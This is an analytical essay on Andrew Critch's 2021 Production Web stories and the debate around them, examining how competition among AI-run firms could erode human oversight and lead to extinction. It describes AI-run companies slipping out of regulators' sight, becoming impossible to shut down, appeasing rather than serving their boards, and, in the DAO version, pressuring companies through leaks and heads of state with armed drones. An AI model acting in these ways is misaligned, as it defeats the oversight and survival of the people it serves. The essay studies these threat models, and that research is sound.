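# How competition among firms sustains itself in Andrew Critch's 2021 Production Web stories

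## What the Production Web stories say

The Production Web is a group of automated companies in a set of short stories by Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher. The companies automate to keep up with one another, start trading mostly among themselves, and eventually run an economy that needs nothing from anyone outside the group. People then die out, because the companies use up land, water and air that humans need and machines do not. No character plans this, and no single machine seizes power. Critch wrote the stories to show how ordinary commercial competition could lead to human extinction once AI can do most of the work of running a firm. The stories are relevant to a debate among AI researchers about whether AI that faithfully serves its owner is enough to keep everyone else safe.

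The stories form the core of Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted on 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI risk researchers publish. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the political economy of machine learning, commented on the post before publication and contributed to its main concept. According to Critch's LessWrong profile, he has a doctorate in mathematics from UC Berkeley, has worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital and has held a research post at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. His listed research interests include race dynamics between companies and between nations.

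### Where the stories came from

Critch had been making the general case for about a year. In May 2020 he and David Krueger, another AI researcher, published a long report on AI and human survival, known as ARCHES. That September he discussed it in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), and named externalities as the most likely source of extinction risk. An externality is an effect of a decision on others that the decision-maker does not count. A carmaker has a clear commercial reason to stop its self-driving cars from crashing, but much less reason to prevent a slow harm to which thousands of companies each contribute a little. Critch expected many competing AI systems with many owners to produce harms of that kind.

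In November, Critch (2020) pressed the point further in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which compared fields of AI research by how much they help humanity survive. He rated work on making a single AI system follow its user's wishes low, and work on how multiple systems and multiple people get along much higher. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI do what its users want, agreed that important problems would remain even if that work succeeded, but asked Critch to be clearer about which of them he thought most dangerous. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of the same problem, was unconvinced by the ranking and asked for more detailed arguments.

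Critch answered both by pointing to the new stories. In the 2021 post, he concedes that its predecessor had stressed many-actor problems "without concrete extinction scenarios". In his reply to Kosoy, he added that failures of this class, which the stories illustrate, made up most of the probability he then gave to advances in AI causing human extinction.

### The plot

The main story, which Critch labels version 1a, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing tech companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and personal relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can also direct their staff and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management jobs at various levels, sometimes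 including the chief executive's. Companies that do not automate their decisions begin to fall behind. The most automated firms close deals faster and negotiate more inventively. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything. These firms can now operate with no input from outside companies. One of them develops an engineering version of the software, which can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

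For a while people do very well, because the companies sell them abundant goods at very low prices. But the firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves regulators with no paper trail to audit. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts don't help either, because antitrust policy in the story judges companies by what they do for consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, nobody can shut the companies down, because their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please people and do less and less for them. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

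Other versions in the same post change which jobs are automated first, who does the banking and how fast it happens, but people die out in those too. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks that Critch wrote with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, retells the story with extinction as only one possible outcome. In this version, humanity must decide when and how to physically stop the companies. At best, people manage an orderly shutdown that causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, they go to war with the companies or perish before they can organize a defense.

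The idea of an economy that gradually stops serving people predates Critch's stories. He credits the term "ascended economy" to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) uses it for a world where algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that make goods for other algorithm-run companies. Alexander begins with a car-battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, each time for sound business reasons. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries power only the trucks that haul raw materials for other firms. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build such an economy.

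### The terms of the debate

The word "multipolar" in Critch's title describes a future in which many powerful actors use AI and none of them is dominant. The usual contrast is with a unipolar future, in which one AI, company or state has overwhelming power. Critch and Russell wrote in 2023 that most research papers on extinction risk from AI focused on a single advanced system with the wrong goals.

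A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts. For an automated chief executive, that is the company's board. Obedient AI tries to do what its own principal wants, a property that the participants in the 2021 debate call intent alignment, or single-single alignment (one AI, one principal). This definition is narrow, so a tobacco company's AI could be perfectly obedient to its board while helping to sell more cigarettes. Obedience also doesn't guarantee that two AIs with rival principals will reach an agreement. Kosoy made the same distinction in her comment on the November 2020 post, separating the alignment of one system with one user from the alignment of all AI systems together with society as a whole. She pointed out that progress on the first might be faster than progress on the second.

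Competitive pressure is the loss of business or influence a firm faces if it does not match its rivals' speed and cost. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, a feedback process that returns a system to its course after a disturbance, as a thermostat turns on the heating when an open window cools a room. In the stories, a firm that keeps its human managers loses business to firms that have replaced theirs, and the economy as a whole continues to automate.

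Critch uses the term robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) for a process that reaches much the same result whoever carries out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there whoever is in front. Gilbert, posting as tkgilbert, explained the idea in terms of markets, where understanding the outcome means looking at whether there are monopolies, how regulation works and who sells to whom before asking what any particular firm did.

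The last term is bargaining failure, in which all parties would prefer a joint agreement but do not reach or keep one. For example, fishing fleets may empty a shared sea even though every captain would be better off if all of them caught less, because a captain who cuts back alone loses income and saves few fish. Critch reads his stories as bargaining failures, since the boards would all like the whole field to slow down but never manage to arrange it.

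### What the post claims

Critch claims that such an outcome is plausible and would not need a single culprit. He describes the cause in two ways that he considers compatible, just as chemistry and biology are compatible descriptions of the human body. In the first, many agents destroyed humanity through their combined behavior, and none of them was chiefly responsible. In the second, competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded people from control of the world, and then from existence.

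The choice matters because each description points to a different remedy. If the trouble lies in the agents, the remedy is to make sure that every one of them has a strong preference against pushing humans aside, whereas trouble in the pressure calls for reducing it and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable and arguably necessary, but that correcting or shutting down individual AI systems or companies would not be enough, since others would carry on.

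Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real event with no one in charge. Trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The crash is a fair illustration of harm without a culprit, but it is weaker support for the rest of the story, because people were able to step in afterward and reverse the damage, and the Production Web story requires that they can't.

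The post is not a forecast and gives no dates. In one version, factories cover the Earth within only a couple of years of the start, but Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen. He presents no formal model, and he does not estimate how much a firm gains by automating or how many firms a self-sufficient group would need. He also offers no solution, and defends the omission: "Bad things can happen even if you don't know how to stop them." He says he believes the problems are tractable but does not try to persuade readers of this in the post.

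Even if the events in a story fit together, the story can't show that they are likely, so readers have to judge each step for themselves. One LessWrong reviewer ranked the post among the most important on the subject but was unconvinced by the efficiency it assumes, pointing out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against a change they dislike. Another reader thought the post was well written but a distraction, because they believed the biggest dangers do come from AI systems acting as agents.

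Critch later estimated the risk from a similar scenario, which he calls "industrial dehumanization". In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives it a 50% chance of causing human extinction, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He gives a further 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities and die out as a result. These figures are his personal judgment, and they do not apply exactly to the 2021 story. By 2024 he expected the process to run its course largely because between 1% and 10% of people, growing more powerful as it went on, would knowingly tolerate it. The 2021 story has no such faction, so competition alone has to sustain the process.

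That makes the harm in the earlier version harder to explain. Each firm behaves sensibly. Its board buys the software because rivals have bought it and the firm would otherwise lose business. Customers pay less than before, and the staff who lose their jobs can afford to retire. Critch maintains that the software in every firm could even be doing what its own board asked. His critics answer that no obedient system would let its owners die. If he is right, everybody dies even though the boards chose reasonably and the software obeyed them.

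## How competition among firms sustains itself in the stories

If everyone in the story behaves sensibly, each step toward the disaster has to benefit the firm that takes it. Critch doesn't number the steps, but his narrative can be divided into six. Most give a firm some advantage and put pressure on its rivals. Each also removes something that would slow the firms down, such as a manager who wants a day to think or an auditor who wants to see the books.

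### From one firm's advantage to a closed web

A firm first automates its decisions, which wins it sales from its rivals until they buy the management software too. This removes a restraint on competition, because human managers worked slowly and could refuse. In Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling, the software's advice also brings managers good publicity and useful contacts, so they have a personal reason to welcome software that will take over their jobs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter that includes an adaptation of the story, describe a manufacturer whose purchasing system places hundreds of orders while its managers are still reviewing the first batch. The managers can't slow the system down, because competitors respond to the market in real time, so the firm automates the managers' work as well.

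In Critch and Russell's version, some firms keep human workers on principle, but they can't match their competitors' prices and soon fall behind. In the end almost every company either automates fully or closes. Customers who would rather buy from a human-run company then no longer can, so their preference can't slow automation either. How much a firm gains by cutting people out is an open question, and if the gain is small, some of these firms could survive.

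*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a real example of AI management, a small San Francisco store called Andon Market where an AI agent decides on stock and prices and hires the employees. The store opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage, so it is not yet evidence that competition would force other stores to follow.

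The first step alone would eventually stop driving competition, since a firm gets no edge from software that all its rivals own. The second step adds to the pressure, because fast firms prefer fast partners. Grey and Segerie give the example of an automated steel manufacturer that asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore. Human-run suppliers need hours or days to check their stock, consult managers and prepare a quote, while automated ones answer in seconds. Within months the manufacturer buys only from automated suppliers, and a supplier with human sales staff loses orders even if its ore is just as good. The manufacturer also loses contact with people outside the firm, who might have slowed it down by asking questions or turning down a deal.

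A deal moves only as fast as the slower party, so the gain from automating depends on how many of a firm's partners have already done it. Critch gives no formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Suppose automation earns a firm an amount b in any case, plus an amount g multiplied by the share s of its partners that are automated, and costs c. Automating pays when

b + gs > c.

With b = 2, g = 10 and c = 5, a firm profits from automating only if more than 30% of its partners have automated. Below that level, early adopters lose money and automation stalls, while above it each new adopter gives the others a stronger reason to follow. If b is larger than c, there is no threshold and automation starts by itself. Critch's story fits this case, because the software makes companies more profitable from the start.

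In the third step, a company uses a version of the software that can do engineering to improve the software itself. Until then, the supply of skilled engineers had limited how fast it could improve. The company pulls ahead, and rivals that had just caught up fall behind again. Critch gives this step a single sentence and doesn't say how fast the software improves. The speed matters because if each upgrade is harder to find than the last, rivals have time to catch up and the competitive pressure eases.

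Fourth, the supply chains close as automated firms come to buy what they need from one another. A construction company that gets its materials, land and power this way never has to wait for a human, and companies outside the group lose both customers and suppliers. Critch and Russell add freight and logistics to the 2021 list of industries, which makes sense because the materials have to be transported. Until this point, outsiders could slow the group down by refusing to supply something it needed. Critch and Russell compare the change to a colony that at first depends on its home nation and later becomes independent enough to revolt. The group might not be able to keep going without human customers, but outsiders would lose their leverage even if it eventually failed.

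### Banks, regulators and rival countries

In the fifth step, the companies' dealings become too fast for the institutions that keep track of them. A firm that stops using human-run banks can pay and receive money as fast as it negotiates, while a rival that still uses them has to wait. Audits could have slowed this process, but regulators in version 1a lose the records they would have checked.

Regulators have more of a chance in Version 1c. Some banks automate and keep the companies' business. Governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Then some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and those countries' output and export earnings boom. Stricter countries either relax their own rules or "fall behind in significance". Each country that relaxes its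 rules makes it harder for the next one to keep its rules strict.

Grey and Segerie describe how companies bargain with governments over regulation. When several governments require human oversight of major business decisions, the companies' management systems announce plans to move to more lenient countries. Those countries offer tax breaks, because an automated company brings in revenue without needing schools or hospitals for its workforce. Politicians in the strict countries get the blame for unemployment and lost taxes. Critch and Russell similarly argue that existing rules like the European Union's data protection regulation may only determine where harmful algorithms operate unless other places adopt similar ones.

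A recent proposal in Argentina gives some idea of how realistic this is. In 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill to create "non-human corporations" run by AI. According to The News International's *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company* (2026), the bill is meant to attract foreign investors and businesses. The motive is the same in version 1c. But the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). After objections in the Senate debate, the government decided to change the rules on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

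The other proposal comes from Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated. A draft law there would let AI agents serve as the legally recognized managers of a new type of company. Quinn reports that the draft would exempt many of the records these companies submit to state regulators from freedom of information requests. Regulators would still see the records, and the companies would operate as tests under state supervision. Stan explained in *Delaware AIC* (2026) that the companies could own property, sign contracts, and be sued. Nobody had introduced the draft in the state legislature by mid-November 2026.

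Argentina's bill shows that at least one government already sees AI-run companies as business worth attracting. Neither proposal shows a strict country giving way because a lax one is drawing its companies away, and version 1c depends on that happening repeatedly. Geography also weakens a company's threat to leave. A company can't move a copper mine, even if it can quickly move its legal home, and a country with many customers can set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there. Grey and Segerie partly allow for this, since in their version the countries that supply raw materials try harder to regulate. Automated industries then leave or stop trading with those countries, which would hurt a steelmaker that needs their ore.

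### Why nobody stops the companies

In the sixth step, people lose their motive, their legal case and finally their means to stop the companies. Cheap goods and generous severance weaken the motive. Critch and Russell write that average quality of life rises in almost every country. The generosity is partly tactical in version 1d, where many homeowners receive free cars, yachts and sometimes houses to keep them from supporting regulation.

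Critch's legal point concerns the consumer welfare standard, which US courts have mostly used in antitrust cases since the late 1970s. Under this standard, a court asks whether a company's conduct harms buyers, for instance through higher prices, lower output or worse products. A company can grow very large and put its competitors out of business without breaking antitrust law if it does so by offering buyers a better deal. A government lawyer who sued a Production Web company would have to show that its customers were worse off, but the evidence would suggest the opposite. A predatory pricing claim, which accuses a company of selling below cost to destroy its rivals and raise prices later, would probably fail too, because these companies have low costs and their prices stay low. The damage to farmland, water and air is an externality that harms people whether or not they buy from the companies,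 and most of it has yet to happen when the lawyer goes to court.

That explains why a court might refuse to break the companies up, but antitrust is only one branch of the law. Pollution rules, water rights and nuisance claims apply to a company that drains a river, however cheap its products are. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* treats the antitrust standard as an obstacle to nearly any case for liability or harm, which is too broad. The rest of the law fails only if regulators can't trace the damage to particular companies, or if governments are afraid of driving the companies abroad, so the legal argument depends heavily on the fifth step. Critch and Russell omit the antitrust passage from their retelling, and the plot works just as well without it.

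By the time people want to stop the companies again, they no longer can. In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments see no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees. Some species lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees that feed them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a report on AI and national security, makes a similar argument using the example of power grids, which a country can't switch off without immense harm. It adds that people will lose the skills they would need to take over again.

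Cheap goods and severance payments make people less likely to object to automation, but they don't push any company to automate further. If the public did turn against it, companies would still have the same commercial reasons to continue. The preference for fast partners, the self-upgrading software and the rivalry between countries do push companies to automate, and each gets stronger the longer it goes on. A policy that weakened one of these would reduce that pressure. For example, if a law made every steelmaker and ore supplier wait a day before closing a deal, an instant quote would be worth much less.

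Dependence on AI falls somewhere between the two groups. For Critch, it mainly makes a shutdown too damaging, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as self-reinforcing, because once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up, and the people who might have managed without it get less practice. If they are right, at least part of the sixth step drives the process as well as protecting it.

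### The same ending by different routes

The other versions change who takes which step. In 1b, the new software writes code, and engineers, sometimes including the chief technology officer, lose their jobs before managers do. Some companies then use it to build negotiation software, because they still have to make deals with customers and each other. Software that decides what to build comes later. The changes in 1c concern banks, regulators and competing governments. In both versions, automation still spreads because it is profitable, and oversight falls behind.

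Version 1d changes much more and involves decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run their rules and payments as software on a shared network and need no human managers. Such organizations already exist, and Argentina's bill would bring them into company law, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). In the story, a company that wants to promote its new digital currency releases free bargaining software. Developers use it to build DAOs that search the web for profitable deals between businesses, arrange them by email and take a cut. There are five of these DAOs after 30 days and dozens after 60. By day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and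 produces five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become roughly 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials.

This version fits the competition argument less well than the others. No human-run company fails because it refuses to automate, and the existing companies profit from working with the DAOs. The DAOs also run anonymous news sites that leak information about companies to make them more willing to deal. Later, armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. A reader could reasonably call that a takeover by AI systems with their own aims. The three factory-building DAOs also agree to divide the planet to avoid a conflict, so competition doesn't prevent every bargain in Critch's stories.

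Critch wrote all of these versions, so they aren't independent tests. He produced 1b and 1c by editing 1a, marking his additions and deletions, and he kept the ending. He writes that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, "only that they fall behind eventually". But skeptics doubt that they will, and none of the versions shows what happens if they don't. A better test would change the competition itself, perhaps with a story in which most industries are protected monopolies or one in which customers insist on dealing with people, to see whether humans survive.

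The variations are useful because they show why a single fix might not be enough. Versions 1b and 1c show how the process could continue even if engineers kept their jobs or banks kept proper records, either of which a reader of 1a might think would keep people safe. Of the four versions, 1c adds the most to the argument, because the authorities resist and Critch explains why they fail.

Grey and Segerie adapted their version from Critch's stories, so its agreement with them isn't independent support. Hendrycks and colleagues provide somewhat more support because they describe a similar loss of control in an argument about national security. But their account of gradual automation ends with people having a marginal role in their own economy, not with extinction.

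In the 2023 retelling, Critch and Russell summarize the mechanism in four points. First, AI spread while it was helping its users. Second, competition led institutions to hand over control gradually, by automating their own work and preferring to trade with other automated companies. Third, people couldn't agree on when and how much to slow down or stop. Fourth, once the closed group had formed, nothing about production or consumption gave its companies a reason to protect human well-being, and they eventually became harmful.

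The list of four points leaves out self-upgrading software and rivalry between countries, which both help drive the 2021 versions. The 2023 story still includes the software, which now arrives before the group of companies forms instead of after, but it omits the rivalry. Critch and Russell apparently think that the wish for speed, the preference for fast partners and the failure to agree are enough to produce the outcome. If so, the argument needs fewer assumptions, but it loses 1c's explanation of why regulators who see the danger still fail.

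The retelling also changes the companies' objective. In 2021 it was, loosely, "maximizing production" in their industries. In 2023 it is a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software has learned by imitating human business leaders. Both versions describe the real objectives as large networks of parameters that people can't easily interpret. The new mixture is more plausible, because few boards would ask for as much production as possible regardless of profit. But the story now requires the software to learn business leaders' ambitions without their limits. Those leaders generally don't want to destroy the water supply their own children drink from, and software that imitated them closely might learn that too.

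### Competitive pressure as a control loop

A thermostat relies on a target temperature, a thermometer to provide the signal and a heater to make the correction. If competitive pressure is a control loop, it should have corresponding parts, but Critch doesn't identify them in an economy.

In Grey and Segerie's version, a chief executive insists on human approval for major automated decisions, and her company takes hours to close deals that competitors close in minutes. Lost business, followed by quarterly returns that trail those of automated rivals, signals that the company is falling behind. The correction comes from shareholders, who revolt. Other companies keep a "human in the loop" policy in name only. For a country, the signal would be falling tax revenue and rising unemployment, and the correction would be a change in the law or a change of government.

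The economy can also correct itself without anyone responding to a signal. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) makes a separate, earlier argument from selection: the firms that grow fastest come to dominate. Firms that pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms that belong to other firms or to nobody. The owners and managers of slow-growing firms don't have to change their minds, because their firms make up less and less of the economy.

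Competition doesn't push firms toward a fixed level of automation. The pressure on a firm depends on the gap between it and its rivals, however automated the whole industry is. This pressure can make slow firms catch up with the leaders, but automation keeps rising only if the leaders also keep advancing. In the stories, self-upgrading software and the growing value of automated partners keep them advancing, because each increase in automation encourages more. Without these two forces, firms might all reach a similar level of automation and stop there.

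Because the signal measures companies against one another, the loop puts a company at a disadvantage if it slows down alone, but not if the whole industry slows down together. Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant is similar, since someone who wants to keep one member from going may find it easier to talk the whole group out of it. The example doesn't show whether competing companies could slow down together.

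Competitive pressure is also weak in some of the industries most important to the story. Water companies and electricity grids often have no direct competitor, so a utility that keeps its human managers may not lose any customers. Pressure to replace them would have to come from investors who want higher returns or governments that want lower bills. Critch includes utilities in the Production Web without explaining how competition would bring them into it.

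A similar loop can push companies toward safety. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete hard to get products to market but rarely race to cut safety testing, because a company that skimps on it faces rejection by regulators, expensive lawsuits and a loss of trust among doctors and patients. Critch agrees that not all robust agent-agnostic processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI. He also acknowledges research showing that the effect of competition on standards varies by industry.

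Critch and Russell suggest a way to give such a loop the signal it would need for automated companies. Firms would report their use of computing power and communications, much as they now report their use of money. One or more institutions would examine these reports worldwide to assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. Critch and Russell leave open whether a government agency, an international organization, a professional body or the public should see the reports. Someone would still have to correct any problem the reports revealed, and a government that acted on a warning could lose companies to a neighbor that ignored it.

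## How obedient AI in each firm can add up to harm

AI systems that each serve their own user well can still do harm because there are so many of them. In Critch and Russell's example, a chatbot persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park, and that person has a relaxing walk. If a million copies persuade a million people to go at once, the park becomes terribly crowded, even though each copy's advice would have been fine on its own.

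A crowded park soon empties again, but the Production Web depends on a harder case, in which owners and their AI systems can see trouble coming and carry on anyway. The stories don't describe one, but Critch gave an example in April 2021 in the comments under his post, mostly in reply to Christiano, who had asked what an obedient AI chief executive would decide to do while its company stopped benefiting people.

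### The board that stops checking

In Critch's example, a board and its automated chief executive begin with regular alignment check-ins, meetings where the board reviews the AI's decisions and corrects it. The check-ins keep the AI closer to the board's wishes, but they slow the company down, and it starts to fall behind its competitors. So the board tells the AI to act more and more without check-ins. The AI might warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway, because "done is better than perfect". The AI obeys and makes many more decisions, and more of them involve compromises that the board wishes it didn't have to make.

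The other boards are doing the same thing. Each board wishes the others would stop, but neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to reach an agreement.

The AI in this example warns the board honestly and obeys its order, but the board has a commercial reason to ignore the warning. A more obedient AI would drop the meetings just as readily. The problem is the order itself, which makes the AI worse at carrying out the board's other wishes. On a smaller scale, an employer who tells an assistant to stop asking questions gets faster work with more mistakes.

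Christiano replied that an AI like this is misaligned, because it keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board really wants. Another reader suggested that Christiano and Critch were picturing different kinds of check-in. If one team can do a check-in in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly off course to begin with, and the board has chosen to let it drift. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, the check-ins were restraining a badly misaligned AI. Critch's example needs check-ins that are easy to do but too slow for the market.

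The argument also assumes that the company must wait for people to review its AI's decisions, and Critch doesn't explain why. A board could review last week's decisions while the AI makes this week's, much as auditors examine accounts after the money has moved. A late review can't restore a drained aquifer, but it could catch a harmful trend that develops over years.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

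Critch thought part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "alignment". Christiano was calling systems either aligned or misaligned. Critch meant roughly how closely a system's behavior matches what its principal wants, a quantity researchers can keep raising without ever reaching the maximum. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but he still thought the AI in the example was clearly misaligned.

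Critch's reason for insisting on degrees was that a number very close to 1 can behave quite differently from 1:

1^1,000,000 = 1, but 0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44.

The natural logarithm of 0.9999 is about −0.0001, so multiplying a million factors of 0.9999 gives roughly e^−100. The product falls to half after about 7,000 multiplications.

Critch doesn't specify what the 0.9999 measures. It could be the chance that the board would approve of any one decision. The result is then the chance that a million decisions in a row are all acceptable, provided that mistakes are independent. But no company needs a perfect record. An AI with this success rate would make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions, which many firms would gladly accept. The danger depends on how many of the mistakes are irreversible. If one in a thousand is, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake is about 10%.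 If one in ten is, the chance is above 99.9%.

The check-in example suggests another reading, in which 0.9999 is the proportion of alignment that remains after each decision. Decisions build on earlier ones, so small departures accumulate until somebody corrects them. If each check-in restores alignment completely, the lowest level alignment reaches depends on how many decisions the AI makes between check-ins.

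| Decisions between check-ins | Alignment just before the next check-in |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% |

On this reading, a board that goes from checking in every 100 decisions to every 1,000 loses relatively little and may think the change was worthwhile. If competition then pushes it to check in only every 10,000 decisions, it loses more than half of what was left.

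The calculation is misleading if anyone besides the board corrects the AI, as customers do by complaining and courts do by awarding damages. The AI might also correct its own errors, since doing so would serve the goals it mostly shares with its board. Critch considered this possibility, which he called a basin of convergence. A system that starts close enough to perfect alignment would move closer, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. He doubted that the basin was wide, or that anyone could define it without considering the social setting, including what other parties were holding out for in negotiations.

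Mistakes may not be independent either. If thousands of firms run copies of the same software, they are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. A long run without errors is then more likely than the multiplication implies, but an error affects many firms at once. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* mentions the related problem of tightly coupled systems, in which a fault in one part spreads quickly to others, and adds that engineers often patch such systems by coupling their parts even more tightly.

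The same post recommends learning from high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Aircraft carrier crews are a standard example. Their routines are designed to catch errors early, so errors seldom have months to accumulate. Critch's arithmetic is a reasonable guide to what could happen once nobody is checking, but it gives no reason to think that competition would stop people from checking. To argue that it would, he relies on the behavior of boards.

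### What boards will accept

A board judges its chief executive by what the competition allows. Critch describes the AI as aligned enough to keep the board "locally happy" with its decisions, given the market it operates in. For example, a chemical company's directors might want to preserve the wetland next to their plant. If a rival drains its own wetland, expands and cuts prices, the directors may sincerely approve draining theirs, because otherwise they would lose the business. They would still prefer that neither company had drained its wetland. Each later decision starts from the situation the last one created, and after enough of them the company is doing things that its directors would have rejected outright at the beginning.

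A commenter on the post pointed out that even a company's owners can lose from decisions that raise its value. They may live in a town that the company poisons, or own shares in a competitor that it destroys for a small gain. An AI that maximizes the value of one company would ignore both losses. This supports Critch's argument, but only if the board gives the AI such a narrow instruction. The large funds that own parts of many competing companies would have a financial reason to ask for a broader one.

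Critch also thinks companies start using a new system once it is reliable enough, without trying to make it as reliable as possible. By default, he expects "enough" to mean that the system can maintain or increase its owner's competitive advantage. A much more demanding test is whether the system is safe for everybody once all the owner's rivals have one too, but no single owner has much reason to apply it.

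Critch and Christiano had already argued in 2020 about whether reliability research makes deployed AI safer. Suppose firms launch an AI system once it scores 95 out of 100 for reliability. Research that raises the score from 90 to 95 in one year instead of two brings the launch forward by a year, but the launched system still scores 95. Critch thought this was roughly how the industry worked, so he saw little direct benefit in some kinds of reliability research. Christiano thought it more plausible that firms weigh several qualities together. If they launch a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150, for example, research could lead them to launch one that scores 90 for reliability and 60 for speed instead of 80 and 70, which would make the deployed system safer.

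When the stories appeared, Christiano pointed out that they fit his model better than Critch's, since the boards accept less reliable systems in exchange for more capable ones. Critch answered that reliability still has to meet a threshold. The two models can be combined if owners refuse any system below a minimum reliability and trade reliability for speed above it. Critch's argument still holds in the combined model, because it depends on the minimum being set by what each owner needs. But his case against reliability research is weaker, because that research could then improve the systems firms choose as well as bring them sooner.

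In a later essay, Critch argued that no technical field, including AI alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply its results. But he had agreed in 2021 that, for any given launch date, better alignment was good and complemented better cooperation.

In Kosoy's restatement of Critch's argument, any method of making AI obedient also makes it somewhat less capable. In a competitive market, AI systems that can't cooperate must therefore give up obedience for capability or be driven out, while systems that can cooperate will make deals that let them all stay obedient. She thought the argument had merit but suspected that obedient AI could work out how to cooperate by itself.

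### Why firms agree on output more easily than on welfare

The companies in the stories cooperate by trading with one another constantly. According to Critch, they bargain successfully over simple goals, such as production, but fail to do so over complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. They also fail over goals that interfere with production, which he says include keeping humans alive. As the companies make more successful deals, their behavior moves further from what people want. Each board approves its own part in this but wishes the others would stop.

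A steel contract is simpler than an agreement to protect human welfare because both sides can count the tons and check the payment. To agree on protecting welfare, firms would have to decide what it includes, who pays for it and how to tell whether someone is cheating.

But some things people need to survive are simple to measure. Two companies can specify the oxygen content of the air or the level of a river as precisely as the grade of a steel beam. If they fail to protect these, the reason must be that protection would reduce their output, not that the requirements are too complex to specify. This is an ordinary externality problem, of a kind that governments have sometimes solved.

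Christiano also questioned how well the companies would cooperate. He argued that a monopoly in the Production Web would charge its customers whatever price earned it the most, and that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch replied that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. Such a deal is plausible and requires no generosity, but it gives the companies no advantage over firms that care about people, because those firms could make the same deal.

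### Two cultures and a faction

Christiano kept asking why the companies that cared least about people would win. Critch had said that those who plan to use their resources only to acquire more tend to outcompete those who want something else, such as for people to have good relationships with their children. To show how this might happen, he imagined two competing cultures, A and B, that both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values.

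Critch describes a subculture, A′, that forms inside A and cares more about efficient business than about human values. The change is subtle enough, by design, that the leaders of A and B never meet to agree on rules against it. A′ comes to dominate public debate in A and builds fully automated companies, which make A more productive than B. Eventually A begins to threaten B's position in the world. By then A's leaders have too little power to suppress A′, so B responds by letting a similar subculture, B′, grow at home. Each advantage is too small to alarm a regulator, but together they shift power toward people who don't put human survival first, and who eventually lose control as well.

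Christiano objected that people who care about human flourishing can also save and invest, so they needn't fall behind. Critch answered that the easiest way for them to gain influence would often be to invest in A′ or copy it. Every such investment adds to the number of organizations that run on A′'s values, and these organizations cooperate easily because they share a goal. A′ also has a reason to persuade everyone else that it isn't a threat. Christiano accepted that A′ would have an advantage once copying it was the best strategy, but he still asked what had put it ahead in the first place. The least developed part of the example is how large that initial advantage could be.

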